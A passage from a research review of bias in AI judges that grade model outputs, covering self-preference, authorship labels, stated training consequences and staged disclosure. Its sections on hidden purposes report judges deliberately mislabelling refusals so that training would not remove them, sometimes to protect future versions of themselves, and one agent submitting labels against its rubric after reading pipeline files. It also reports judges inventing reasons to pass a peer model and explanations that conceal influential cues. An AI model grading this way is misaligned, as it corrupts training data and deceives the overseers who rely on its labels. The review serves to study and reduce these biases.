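| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten judges scored a set higher when the prompt called it their own than when it credited another model. Six raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the former, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the latter. Even Grok 4.3 and the smaller Qwen model, which had marked their own sets down when grading blind, favoured sets labelled as their own.

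Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment on 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale, a much smaller effect. It raised the novelty score by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. They did not test tasks with checkable answers, which give a judge more evidence than the author's name.

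These results matter most for systems in which a model reviews and revises its own work, because developers often state in the prompt whose work it is. They can leave this out without depriving the judge of any information about quality.

### Disguising the style

Most outputs have a style, so deleting the names may leave nearly all of the bias in place. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions and compared each judge's ranking of an answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Judges favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced this effect by about 8 percent, although one would expect it to increase. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own. The study suggests that judges prefer a shared style or certain kinds of evidence, which they could do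 without recognising an answer as their own.

A developer could go further and rewrite the output. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each generator chose an option and gave a short reason. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's and judged which was correct. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, and only verdicts that held when they swapped the answers' order.

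The researchers focused on cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong, so any preference for it was a mistake. Here, self-recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63. They then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table gives the results for four of the nine judges.

| Judge | Chose the other model's correct answer (%) | Recognised its own answers (%) |
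|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 → 33.5 | 8.3 → 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 67.0 → 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3 → 31.4 | 76.2 → 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 → 63.9 | 46.2 → 42.8 |

Replacing two words with synonyms improved every judge's verdicts by 3 to 7 points. The altered answers could also have lost votes because the synonyms made them worse, so Mahbub and Feng had thirty annotators compare 500 answers with their altered versions. The annotators detected no difference in quality. The synonyms also had much less effect when a judge compared answers from two other models.

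It is less certain that reduced recognition caused the improvement. Mistral-Small had the largest gain, although it almost never recognised its own answers to begin with. Similarly, in a test on code, Llama-3.3-70B chose GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct programs over its own wrong ones 55 percent of the time after another model restyled the wrong ones, up from 23 percent, yet its recognition rate stayed at about 14 percent. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 22 cases, so this may be noise.

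The synonyms have a drawback even if they don't affect recognition, because they also make a judge less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is right. Over all the pairs, accuracy rose for six judges and fell for three. It fell most, by 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges that most needed the correction. The method also requires the developer to know which answer is the judge's and to alter only that one. Mahbub and Feng did not test altering both.

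### Why fuller masking failed

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers would read like its own work. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both recognition and self-preference rose.

Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge falling back on what the answers claim. A model that chose option B will probably still consider B correct when it acts as judge, so it prefers the answer that says B, whatever the style. They call this shared belief. The same belief would let a judge guess which answer is its own. Paraphrasing could also have contributed by weakening the competing answer, since the annotators had checked only the synonyms, not the paraphrases.

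To compare the effects of style and belief, researchers swapped the reasoning attached to the two options, so the competitor's option came with reasoning in the judge's own style and the judge's option came with the competitor's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when it came with reasoning they had written. The weaker judges did not, and their accuracy fell. Style can therefore outweigh belief in some judges, which is why masking style can help.

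Masking cannot remove a mistaken belief that the answer shares with the judge, because the judge has to grade the answer's claims. A developer can check whether a mask hides the author by asking the judge to identify it, but a judge that does no better than chance may still favour answers that share its mistakes. The simplest protection is to exclude a model from judging its own outputs, as Mahbub and Feng recommend. However, models from the same family may share both style and mistakes, and models from different developers can share mistakes too.

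### Preferring an answer because it is better

A model that writes the best answers should prefer its own most of the time, so a high rate of self-preference is weak evidence of bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) controlled for quality by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where an answer key or a test can show whether an answer is correct. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

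Chen and colleagues looked at the questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly. They call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer was right. On MATH500, 96.6 percent of Qwen2.5-72B's preferences for its own answer were legitimate. On the factual and coding questions, the figure for the largest Qwen and Llama models was between 81 and 89 percent.

However, when Qwen2.5-72B answered a MATH500 question incorrectly, it still preferred its own answer 86 percent of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom the one that was wrong. Suppose that a judge and a competitor disagree on 1,000 questions and the judge is right on 960. If it chooses its own answer on 950 of those and on 34 of the other 40, then 97 percent of its choices in its own favour are legitimate, but it picks its own wrong answer 85 percent of the time. The first percentage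 makes the judge look trustworthy, even though it will rarely catch its own mistakes.

Stronger models tended to show this harmful self-preference more often, but that does not mean they favour an answer because it is theirs. A judge that could not solve a problem may not recognise the correct solution either, and might vote for any plausible wrong answer.

### Comparing with another model's wrong answer

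Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The competing correct answer stayed the same. If s(own) is the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer and s(other) is the probability that it votes for the replacement, the excess is

Δs = s(own) − s(other).

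An excess of zero means that the judge is equally likely to be misled by either wrong answer. For tasks without an answer key, such as summarising news, a "wrong" answer is one that a panel of neutral models, or in one case GPT-5, rated worse.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experimental designs, including those of Chen and colleagues and of Mahbub and Feng. The table shows some of their results.

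| Judge | Task | Average vote for its own worse answer (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions (MMLU) | 65.4 | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions (MMLU) | 62.0 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual questions (MMLU) | 35.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long passages (QuALITY) | 35.3 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Long passages (QuALITY) | 33.5 | −7.6 |
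| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2 | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to factual questions an average vote of 62 percent. It would have given another model's wrong answers about 43 percent, so at most 19 points can come from a preference for its own answers. GPT-4 was much less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeds this baseline. The introduction and conclusion say the control explains the other 89.6 percent, although the abstract could be read as saying that this share survives the control. The average also combines widely varying results, with negative excesses for some judges offsetting positive ones for others. For the two 70-billion-parameter judges in the table, about a third of the effect remained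 on factual questions. The mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 questions.

The replacement answers might have been better or worse than the judge's own, even though both were wrong. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then only those from models of similar ability. The results were consistent with the main analysis. Leaving out models from the judge's own family also made little difference.

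The reason a judge votes for a wrong answer affects the remedy, though it hardly matters to someone who just needs a correct verdict. If the judge cannot solve the problem, hiding the author won't help, but a reference answer might. For rankings, it matters more whether the judge accepts its own model's mistakes more often than other models' mistakes. A judge that accepts them equally often is inaccurate but doesn't especially favour its own model, while an excess of 20 points gives its model an advantage over the others.

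The control also casts doubt on one proposed remedy, having judges reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. When Roytburg and colleagues measured the excess instead, the results were inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500, the excess was −2.8 points without reasoning and 18.4 points with it.

### Source, date and status

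Labels can describe an author without naming one. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. They added a sentence about each response with an invented label, such as "written recently (in 2025)" for one and "a long time ago (in 1950)" for the other. Then they swapped the two sentences and ran the judge again.

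The size of a shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picks the first response when the labels are swapped. For example, if a judge chooses the first story in 80 of 100 pairs when that story is labeled "educated" and in 30 when it is labeled "uneducated", the shift is 50 points. The paper's text describes the measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables contain negative values, which are possible for a difference in rates but not for a share. As with the mean ΔJ, flips in opposite directions cancel out.

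The table gives the results for stories. The last column is the share of the judge's explanations that mentioned the author's education when education was the label being tested.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated | Mentioned education (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5 |
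| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13.0 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5 |

On the factual questions, GPT-4o shifted by 30 points in favour of the newer date. A 1950 date is some reason to distrust a scientific explanation, but Claude-3-Haiku's 71-point shift was on stories, where age is a much weaker sign of quality. On the factual questions, GPT-4o also preferred an expert to an unknown source by 18 points, compared with 7 points for a human author not called an expert. Most judges favoured older authors over younger ones. Gender had little effect, with shifts between −6 and 4 points, and ethnicity had no consistent effect.

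The average shift was about 18 points on factual questions and 23 on stories. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found the same preferences for recent text and for experts over other humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown sources. All of these judges are now old, so the sizes of these shifts may not apply to current models. But labels also changed the scores given by the much newer judges that Chae and colleagues tested.

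### Why a judge's reasons are not enough

Marioriyad and colleagues asked the judges for a short reason with every verdict and counted how often the reasons mentioned the label. On average, the judges mentioned it in about 10 percent of their explanations for factual questions and 2 percent for stories. Claude-3-Haiku never mentioned the date of a story, despite its 71-point shift. The judges almost never mentioned the labels for human and machine authors, and cited qualities of the text instead.

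A developer who read these explanations to look for bias would therefore miss most of it. The explanations could also suggest bias where there is little. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations for factual questions, but swapping the labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Mentioning a cue does not remove its effect either. The same judge mentioned dates in 57 percent of its explanations for those questions, and its verdicts still shifted by 32 points.

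The format may be partly responsible, because the prompt put the verdict before the reason, so the explanation could not have guided the choice. Judges that reason first might mention labels more often, but they could still leave out what influenced them. More fundamentally, an explanation covers a single verdict under a single set of labels. To find out whether a label changed that verdict, a developer has to run the judge on the same output with the label changed or removed.

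Swapping labels measures the difference in scores between them but doesn't show which label causes it. In the KAIST study, only the comparison with blind scores showed that GPT-5.5 was penalising other models' work and not inflating its own. Developers who remove labels should remove them from every output and leave no placeholder. Judges ranked "unknown" sources last in the tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, and *Same Text, Different Filename* found that texts without an informative label often did worse than those labelled as written by a person or a model.

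## Hiding what the verdict will be used for

A prompt that hides who wrote an output may still reveal how the judge's verdict will be used, for instance to select training data or decide whether a model is released. Two studies tested whether including this information changes verdicts.

### Labels that would train a refusal away

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) began *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* with a pattern they had noticed while reviewing safety audits for Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, sometimes gave the wrong label when a Claude model had stopped or delayed an experiment that would harm fictional AI subjects.

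To study this more carefully, they chose 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction from its operator, the person or company deploying it. In ten of them, the operator wanted help with experiments designed to distress AI models, and in the other eight, with a system for monitoring citizens or classifying them by their politics.

The judge read a transcript and labelled the model "compliant" or "non-compliant" with its operator's instructions. The model had refused every time, so the correct label was always "non-compliant", however good its reasons were. Lynch and colleagues labelled the transcripts by hand, and judges from OpenAI and Google agreed with their labels. The researchers concede that "compliant" is defensible for a handful of transcripts, such as those where the model followed a later instruction.

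They then wrote three versions of the prompt. In the standard version, the judge was a classifier in its own developer's training pipeline, and "non-compliant" transcripts would become negative examples, which teach future models to avoid similar behaviour. The correct label would therefore help to train the refusal away. In the reversed version, "compliant" transcripts would become the negative examples, so the correct label would not have this effect. The third version described the judge's role but left out the consequence of each label.

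Each judge made 90 calls per version, five per transcript. The table gives the share of calls that returned the wrong label. Its last column comes from a later test that also removed the description of the judge's role.

| Judge | Correct label trains the refusal away (%) | Consequence not stated (%) | Role not stated either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6 | 27.8 | not tested |
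| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4 | 18.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 25.6 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2 | 22.2 | 18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 38.9 | 51.1 |

Leaving out one sentence lowered the error rate by 40 to 58 points. Reversing the consequence lowered it further, to 16.7 percent for Mythos Preview and 3.3 percent for Opus 4.8.

The reversal helps rule out self-preference as the main cause. If Claude judges sided with a Claude model because they share its style or values, they would make the same errors whichever label led to negative examples.

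The low error rates under reversal do not show that the judges became more reliable. A judge biased toward protecting the refusal can do so in that version by giving the correct label, so its correct answers may reflect that bias rather than accurate grading. The study also has no transcripts in which the model obeyed, so it measures only false acceptances, and a judge that always answered "non-compliant" would have scored perfectly.

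In the reasoning summaries available to Lynch and colleagues, some judges recognised the model's refusal but chose the wrong label because they expected training on the correct one to weaken behaviour they approved of. Some described the training as a change to future versions of themselves, while others objected to discouraging such refusals in any model.

A 10,000-token limit initially made the effect look smaller, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of tokens before it reached a label. Its error rate was 50.0 percent under that limit and rose to 74.4 percent with 32,000 tokens, when it almost always finished.

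Other developers' models had far lower error rates with the standard prompt: 1.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.1 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.2 percent for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4 percent for Kimi K2.6. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking developers by these figures, because they chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend and did not search equally for subjects that might sway the other models. The comparison does show that the prompt's wording alone does not force a judge to give the wrong label.

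### What the judge can still infer

When the prompt did not state the verdict's consequence, the five Claude judges still gave the wrong label in 19 to 39 percent of calls. One possible reason is that the prompt still described the judge as a classifier in a training pipeline. This implies that the labels will affect training, though not in which direction.

Lynch and colleagues therefore deleted that description as well, in a preliminary test with four of the judges. Only Opus 4.7 clearly improved, by 16.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 28). Sonnet 4.6 made more errors, but the increase could be due to chance. The average error rate across the four judges fell only from 26 to 24 percent. If a judge tends to repeat its answer on the same transcript, 90 calls on 18 transcripts provide less information than 90 separate cases would.

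So most of the remaining errors probably have another cause. In the errors Lynch and colleagues inspected, no judge gave the likely use of the label as its reason. The judges usually reinterpreted the question, for example by counting a refusal as obedience to some higher-level instruction.

Even from the shortest prompt, a judge could guess why somebody wants transcripts labelled "compliant" or "non-compliant". An agent can also find the purpose in its files. In one simulated task, Opus 4.7 had to label transcripts before a deadline for collecting training data. It read the pipeline's documentation, recognised that "non-compliant" labels would train models not to refuse, and submitted "compliant" labels that contradicted the rubric. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 labelled accurately in similar runs. A developer who removes the purpose from a prompt also has to check any folders the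 judge can open.

Lynch and colleagues saw the same effect when the labelling came at the end of a longer task. They asked the auditor model in the Petri tool to end its audit by writing a report and labelling the audited model. When the correct label would lead to training that removed the audited model's refusal, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no errors. With the consequence reversed, none of the three made an error in 30 runs. In one report, Opus 4.6 accurately described a refusal and then labelled it "compliant".

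### A tighter rubric

Many judges reinterpreted the question, so Lynch and colleagues also tried a more precise rubric. It defined a model as non-compliant if it refused, delayed, questioned or failed to carry out an instruction, even for ethical reasons.

This reduced wrong labels more than hiding the consequence did. With the standard consequence still in the prompt, Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, compared with 27.8 percent when only the consequence was hidden. Error rates for the other Claude judges fell to between 6.7 and 23.3 percent, and those for other developers' models fell mostly to zero or close to it.

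However, several Claude judges then often gave no usable label, mostly because they refused to. The share of calls without one was 75.6 percent for Mythos Preview, 47.8 percent for Opus 4.6, 37.8 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 34.4 percent for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's 90 calls produced 68 without a label, 16 correct labels and 6 wrong ones, so 27 percent of the labels it did give were wrong. Opus 4.8 was the exception, with 83 correct labels, 6 wrong ones and 1 call without a label.

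A missing label is usually better than a wrong one, because the developer can see it and send the transcript to a person. A pipeline that discards unlabelled transcripts loses this advantage. In Mythos Preview's case, it would discard three quarters of the refusals, which would distort the training data nearly as much as if the judge had mislabelled them.

### An option to abstain

For the third remedy, Lynch and colleagues added a label that let the judge decline. They used the original rubric, again with the standard consequence. The Claude judges chose this label in most calls, and none of them gave the correct label. Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 4.4 percent of calls, Opus 4.8 in 16.7 percent and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7 percent.

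These errors are harder to excuse than the earlier ones because the judge was allowed to abstain. They also depended on the consequence, since no Claude judge gave the wrong label in more than 3.3 percent of calls when the consequence was reversed. Other developers' judges showed no such drop. GPT-5.5 never abstained and was correct in 86.7 percent of calls, and Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained in 8.9 percent and was correct in 87.8 percent.

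Giving the Claude judges an option to abstain turned most of their wrong labels into open refusals. This is an improvement, but it did not produce the labels that the developer wanted. Hiding the consequence removes a reason to refuse or mislabel. It can be combined with a tighter rubric, which removes an ambiguity that remains when the consequence is hidden.

### Stated consequences in safety grading

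Lynch and colleagues had searched for cases where the consequence would conflict with a judge's values. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested more general consequences on a much larger and more varied set of responses.

The experiment used 1,520 responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and one general-quality benchmark, MT-Bench. The responses were of four types, which the paper calls correct, incorrect (subtly harmful or misleading), refusal and jailbroken (openly harmful). Three open-weight judges labelled every response "safe" or "unsafe" under four conditions, giving 18,240 verdicts.

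The baseline prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. The others added that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be permanently withdrawn, or that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users. The measure of the effect is

ΔV = 100 × (share called unsafe with the consequence − share called unsafe without it).

A negative ΔV means that the judge became more lenient. If "safe" counts as acceptance, ΔV is the mean ΔJ multiplied by −100.

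Gupta and colleagues found the largest effects on subtly harmful responses. The table gives the percentage of those responses in HarmBench that each judge labeled unsafe.

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Withdrawal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

The paper's headline figure is DeepSeek-R1's drop of 9.8 percentage points, or about 15 of 150 responses. The abstract links this drop to warnings about retraining and decommissioning, but it occurred in the condition where high scores led to deployment.

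The effect was much weaker on WildGuard, the other safety benchmark. Across all four types of response, the detailed results average −2.7 points on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard, or −1.6 overall. The paper reports larger average effects, between −2.2 and −3.5 points for each judge and condition. It describes these averages as covering both benchmarks, but several match the HarmBench results alone.

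Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety benchmarks showed leniency, but that count includes comparisons with no change. In the detailed tables, the share called unsafe fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. On WildGuard, it fell in 16 and rose in 13. The comparisons also aren't independent, because all three consequences share one baseline. If a judge was unusually strict in the baseline run, it would appear lenient in all three comparisons.

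Results on MT-Bench, which that count leaves out, were mixed. The share of flawed responses that DeepSeek-V3 marked unsafe fell by 12.5 points in the deployment condition, more than the headline figure. But all three judges marked refusals unsafe more often under every consequence, by up to 11.3 points for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1's results on this benchmark come from about ten verdicts per condition.

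Greater leniency also reduced some errors. When Qwen2.5-72B saw the retraining warning on HarmBench, it called fewer subtly harmful responses unsafe, but also fewer correct ones (7.3 percent, down from 10.0). By the signal detection measures that Cai and colleagues used, the judge became more willing to accept responses (c fell from −0.78 to −0.95) but no worse at telling subtly harmful responses from correct ones (d′ stayed at 1.0).

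### Did the consequence cause the leniency?

Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter, because a harmful model could then reach millions of people. The judges became more lenient instead. Gupta and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that training has made models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. A simpler explanation would be that the judges favour the evaluated model, since a lenient verdict helps that model in all three conditions, by sparing it retraining or withdrawal or by getting it deployed.

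The added text might also have had an effect regardless of what it described. Each consequence came with a heading that marked it as important and a remark about the evaluation's purpose, while the baseline had nothing in their place. A neutral sentence of the same length would have been a better control. A version in which high scores led to withdrawal would have tested whether judges favour the model, much as the reversed prompt did for Lynch and colleagues.

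The judges' reasoning also differed between the two studies. Claude judges often discussed the consequence openly. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's responses for words that would show awareness of the consequence and found none. That would fit Mari Oriyad and colleagues' finding that judges seldom acknowledge the cues that influence them. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear at least occasionally in reasoning about harmful requests. The count of zero may therefore mean that the search did not work.

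An average shift of 1.6 points and a shift of 40 to 58 points are compatible because the studies tested different things. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts in which the correct label would undo behaviour that the judge was likely to defend. Gupta and colleagues gave general warnings about an unnamed model. A developer who grades ordinary outputs should expect an effect closer to the smaller one, at least with judges like those three. The larger effect is a concern when labelling training data on contested subjects, where a judge may have preferences about what future models learn.

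### Does a judge need to know the purpose?

Hiding the purpose has a drawback if a judge is allowed to decline work it considers harmful, because the judge can't object to a use it doesn't know about. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, permits Claude to act as a conscientious objector if it objects openly and does not undermine human oversight. A developer could hide the purpose to get labels for a project the judge would have refused to help with, such as training a model to assist with mass surveillance. A refusal might also have made someone reconsider the project.

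This is a serious objection, but judges that knew the purpose did not reliably refuse openly. Under the original rubric with no option to abstain, each Claude judge returned a label in at least 88.9 percent of calls, and most of those labels were wrong. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports both open refusal and covert misgrading in another experiment, where a low score meant that another model would be shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, but Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. The motive is not necessarily loyalty to other AI systems, since *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with four models, found that the effect was no stronger for an AI peer than for a human employee who would be fired.

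A developer who tells the judge what its verdict will be used for should also let it abstain, and count abstentions separately from verdicts. Without that option, the judge has information that can bias its label but no convenient way to use it legitimately.

The purpose can also indicate how strict the grading should be. For example, a medical chatbot for the public needs stricter grading than a tool for doctors. But a developer can put the required standard in the rubric without describing what will happen to the model. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, telling judges that the model would be deployed to millions of users did not make them stricter overall, so stating the use is an unreliable way to convey a standard.

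Developers can also disclose part of the purpose. A blinded assessor in a clinical trial still knows what the ratings are for and can refuse to take part. A developer could likewise tell a judge that its labels will be used for training without revealing which label produces negative examples. Lynch and colleagues tested such a prompt, which omitted the consequence, and removing the remaining context clearly helped only one of four judges. Partial disclosure therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. A judge could then decline all training work, but could not object to a particular direction of training.

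To allow for that narrower objection, the developer could describe the whole project to the model in a separate run and ask whether it would take part, then hide the consequence from the grading runs. Neither study tested this. The same model may agree in one run and refuse in another, so the developer would have to ask several times and decide beforehand how many refusals would stop the project.

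## Making the judge record evidence before it learns the rest

Some information helps a judge but may bias it if shown too early. Under staged disclosure, a program saves the judge's assessment of the primary evidence, such as the task and the output, before it shows the judge anything else. The judge may revise its assessment after each new item, but the program keeps the earlier version and logs every change.

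In METR's array example, the judge could first see the task, the test results and the code without its comments, and might object that the function skips empty positions. It would then read the agent's comment about the JavaScript standard. If it withdrew the objection, the log would show that it did so after reading the comment, and a person could check whether the comment was true. If the judge read everything at once, it would return only its final verdict.

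### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists developed this method for evidence that they cannot withhold. A fingerprint examiner has to compare a print from the crime scene, called the trace, with a suspect's print, called the reference. Crime-scene prints are often smudged, and an examiner who has already studied the suspect's print may see matching details in the smudge. The reasoning is then circular, because the suspect's print influences how the examiner reads the evidence against the suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI's laboratory moved towards a more linear procedure partly because an official inquiry found circular reasoning in a well-known error. The laboratory had wrongly matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer.

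Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a remedy for DNA analysis. The examiner documents the trace before seeing the reference, and may revise that analysis afterwards as long as the changes are documented too. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, since recording a change makes possible bias visible but does not prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), has four steps:

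1. The examiner analyses the trace without seeing the reference, and documents the analysis.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in each judgement.
3. The examiner receives the reference and makes the comparison.
4. The examiner may revise the original analysis, but only within set limits.

The letter suggests that a laboratory could cap the number of changes to the first analysis, or let examiners add to it but delete nothing. The laboratory could also make the limit depend on confidence, so that tentative judgements are easy to revise, but changing a confident one requires blind review by a second examiner or is forbidden. If an examiner records low confidence in much of the trace, the laboratory can have several people analyse it independently before any of them sees the suspect's print.

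Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the method to expert decisions in general. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* summarises the rules as requiring that experts see only information relevant to their task and start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A detective would therefore watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) turned the rules into a worksheet on which analysts rate each item by these three criteria and note when they considered it. The criteria can conflict. For example, a generator's explanation may be both highly relevant and highly biasing.

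### Tests of the order on people

There is little evidence that changing the order in which people see information protects them from bias. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, most of them laypeople. Everyone read about a fictitious man imprisoned for rape and scored his risk of reoffending with a standard checklist, which put it below average. They then said whether their own assessment matched that result. Among participants who saw only the facts needed for the checklist, 48 percent gave a different assessment, almost always a higher one. Among those who also read irrelevant details, such as his lack of empathy for the victim, 76 percent differed from the checklist when the details came before it and 72 percent when they came after.

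Jeff Kukucka, who helped to create LSU-E, and Adele Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E excludes irrelevant information entirely rather than just delaying it. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere argue that forensic psychologists have little guidance on what is relevant, so they often use irrelevant information anyway. The experiment also omitted an important part of staged disclosure. Participants completed the checklist before reading the irrelevant details but did not record their own estimate of the risk, so they had no earlier judgement to defend or revise.

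Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) did record a first judgement in their study of death investigators, *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*. They sent 252 people four cases, each involving a single gunshot wound. For each case, everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, along with a story and scene photographs that suggested either suicide or homicide. Participants gave a conclusion after each kind of material and could not change the first one.

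Final answers matched the story more often when the autopsy came first, the order LSU would suggest. Among people given the suicide story, 68 percent of final answers were suicide when the autopsy came first, compared with 45 percent when the story came first. Among those given the homicide story, 80 percent and 59 percent were homicide, respectively. These percentages are approximate because many participants skipped questions, but recording a conclusion from the autopsy clearly did not stop people from abandoning it.

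They may have been right to abandon their first answer. A wound often cannot show who fired the gun, so the story is legitimate evidence about the manner of death. Recording the first answer is still useful because it shows how much the final conclusion depends on the story.

Some examiners object to restrictions altogether. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a persistent argument that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. If most suspects who confess are guilty, for example, an examiner who knows about a confession will be right more often by leaning towards a match. William Thompson, a co-author of the 2015 letter, answered with a mathematical model in which irrelevant context can lower the threshold for declaring a match and so markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. A jury that hears about both the confession and the match will also treat them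 as independent evidence, even though the confession helped to produce the match.

### One pair of summaries under five conditions

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, applied a related procedure to automated judges. They built a dataset of 1,000 summaries, some by language models and some by older programs that extract sentences from the source. The judges preferred the language models' summaries in at least 97% of comparisons, which would have made it hard to separate a label's effect from a real difference in quality. So for most experiments, one language model wrote both summaries in a pair, as paraphrases of each other.

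Suppose a model summarises an article on tidal power twice, in different words but equally well. The table shows this invented pair under each of the study's five conditions.

| Condition | What the judge sees | What the result isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Summaries 1 and 2 without labels | Any preference between the texts themselves |
| Truth | 1 labelled as a language model's, 2 as an older program's | The effect of adding labels, compared with Blind |
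| Flip | The same labels, swapped | Whether the verdict follows the label, in which case it should switch to the other summary |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge that carries no information | Whether any official-looking mark changes the verdict |
| Reveal-After | The swapped labels, then the Truth labels once the judge has given a verdict | Whether the judge revises a verdict when only the labels change |

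The name "Truth" fits only pairs that have two kinds of author. Here a language model wrote both summaries, so one of the two labels is always false.

Five small open-weight judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, graded the pairs by three procedures. In the baseline, the judge named the better summary or declared a tie, and briefly explained why. The structured reasoning prompt also told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third procedure, Proof-Before-Preference (PBP), the judge first wrote notes on each of those criteria, supporting every note with a quotation, and gave no verdict. The notes were then locked so the judge could not edit them. Using only these notes, it scored each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, and the total decided the verdict.

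### How far the verdicts moved

The table shows the share of verdicts for summary 1, summary 2 and a tie, calculated from the paper's counts and averaged over the five judges.

| Condition | Baseline (%) | Structured reasoning (%) | PBP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 51 / 49 / 0 | 14 / 9 / 76 | 5 / 5 / 89 |
| Truth | 92 / 8 / 0 | 79 / 7 / 14 | 6 / 5 / 89 |
| Flip | 86 / 14 / 0 | 78 / 8 / 14 | 6 / 6 / 89 |
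| Placebo | 76 / 24 / 0 | 58 / 26 / 16 | 6 / 6 / 89 |

Labels greatly changed the baseline judges' verdicts, even with structured reasoning, but hardly changed the verdicts with PBP. Judges that considered the four criteria called most pairs a tie when they saw no labels, but rarely did so when they saw them. "Structured reasoning" may be too strong a name for this procedure, because the printed prompt only lists the criteria and asks for the verdict before the explanation.

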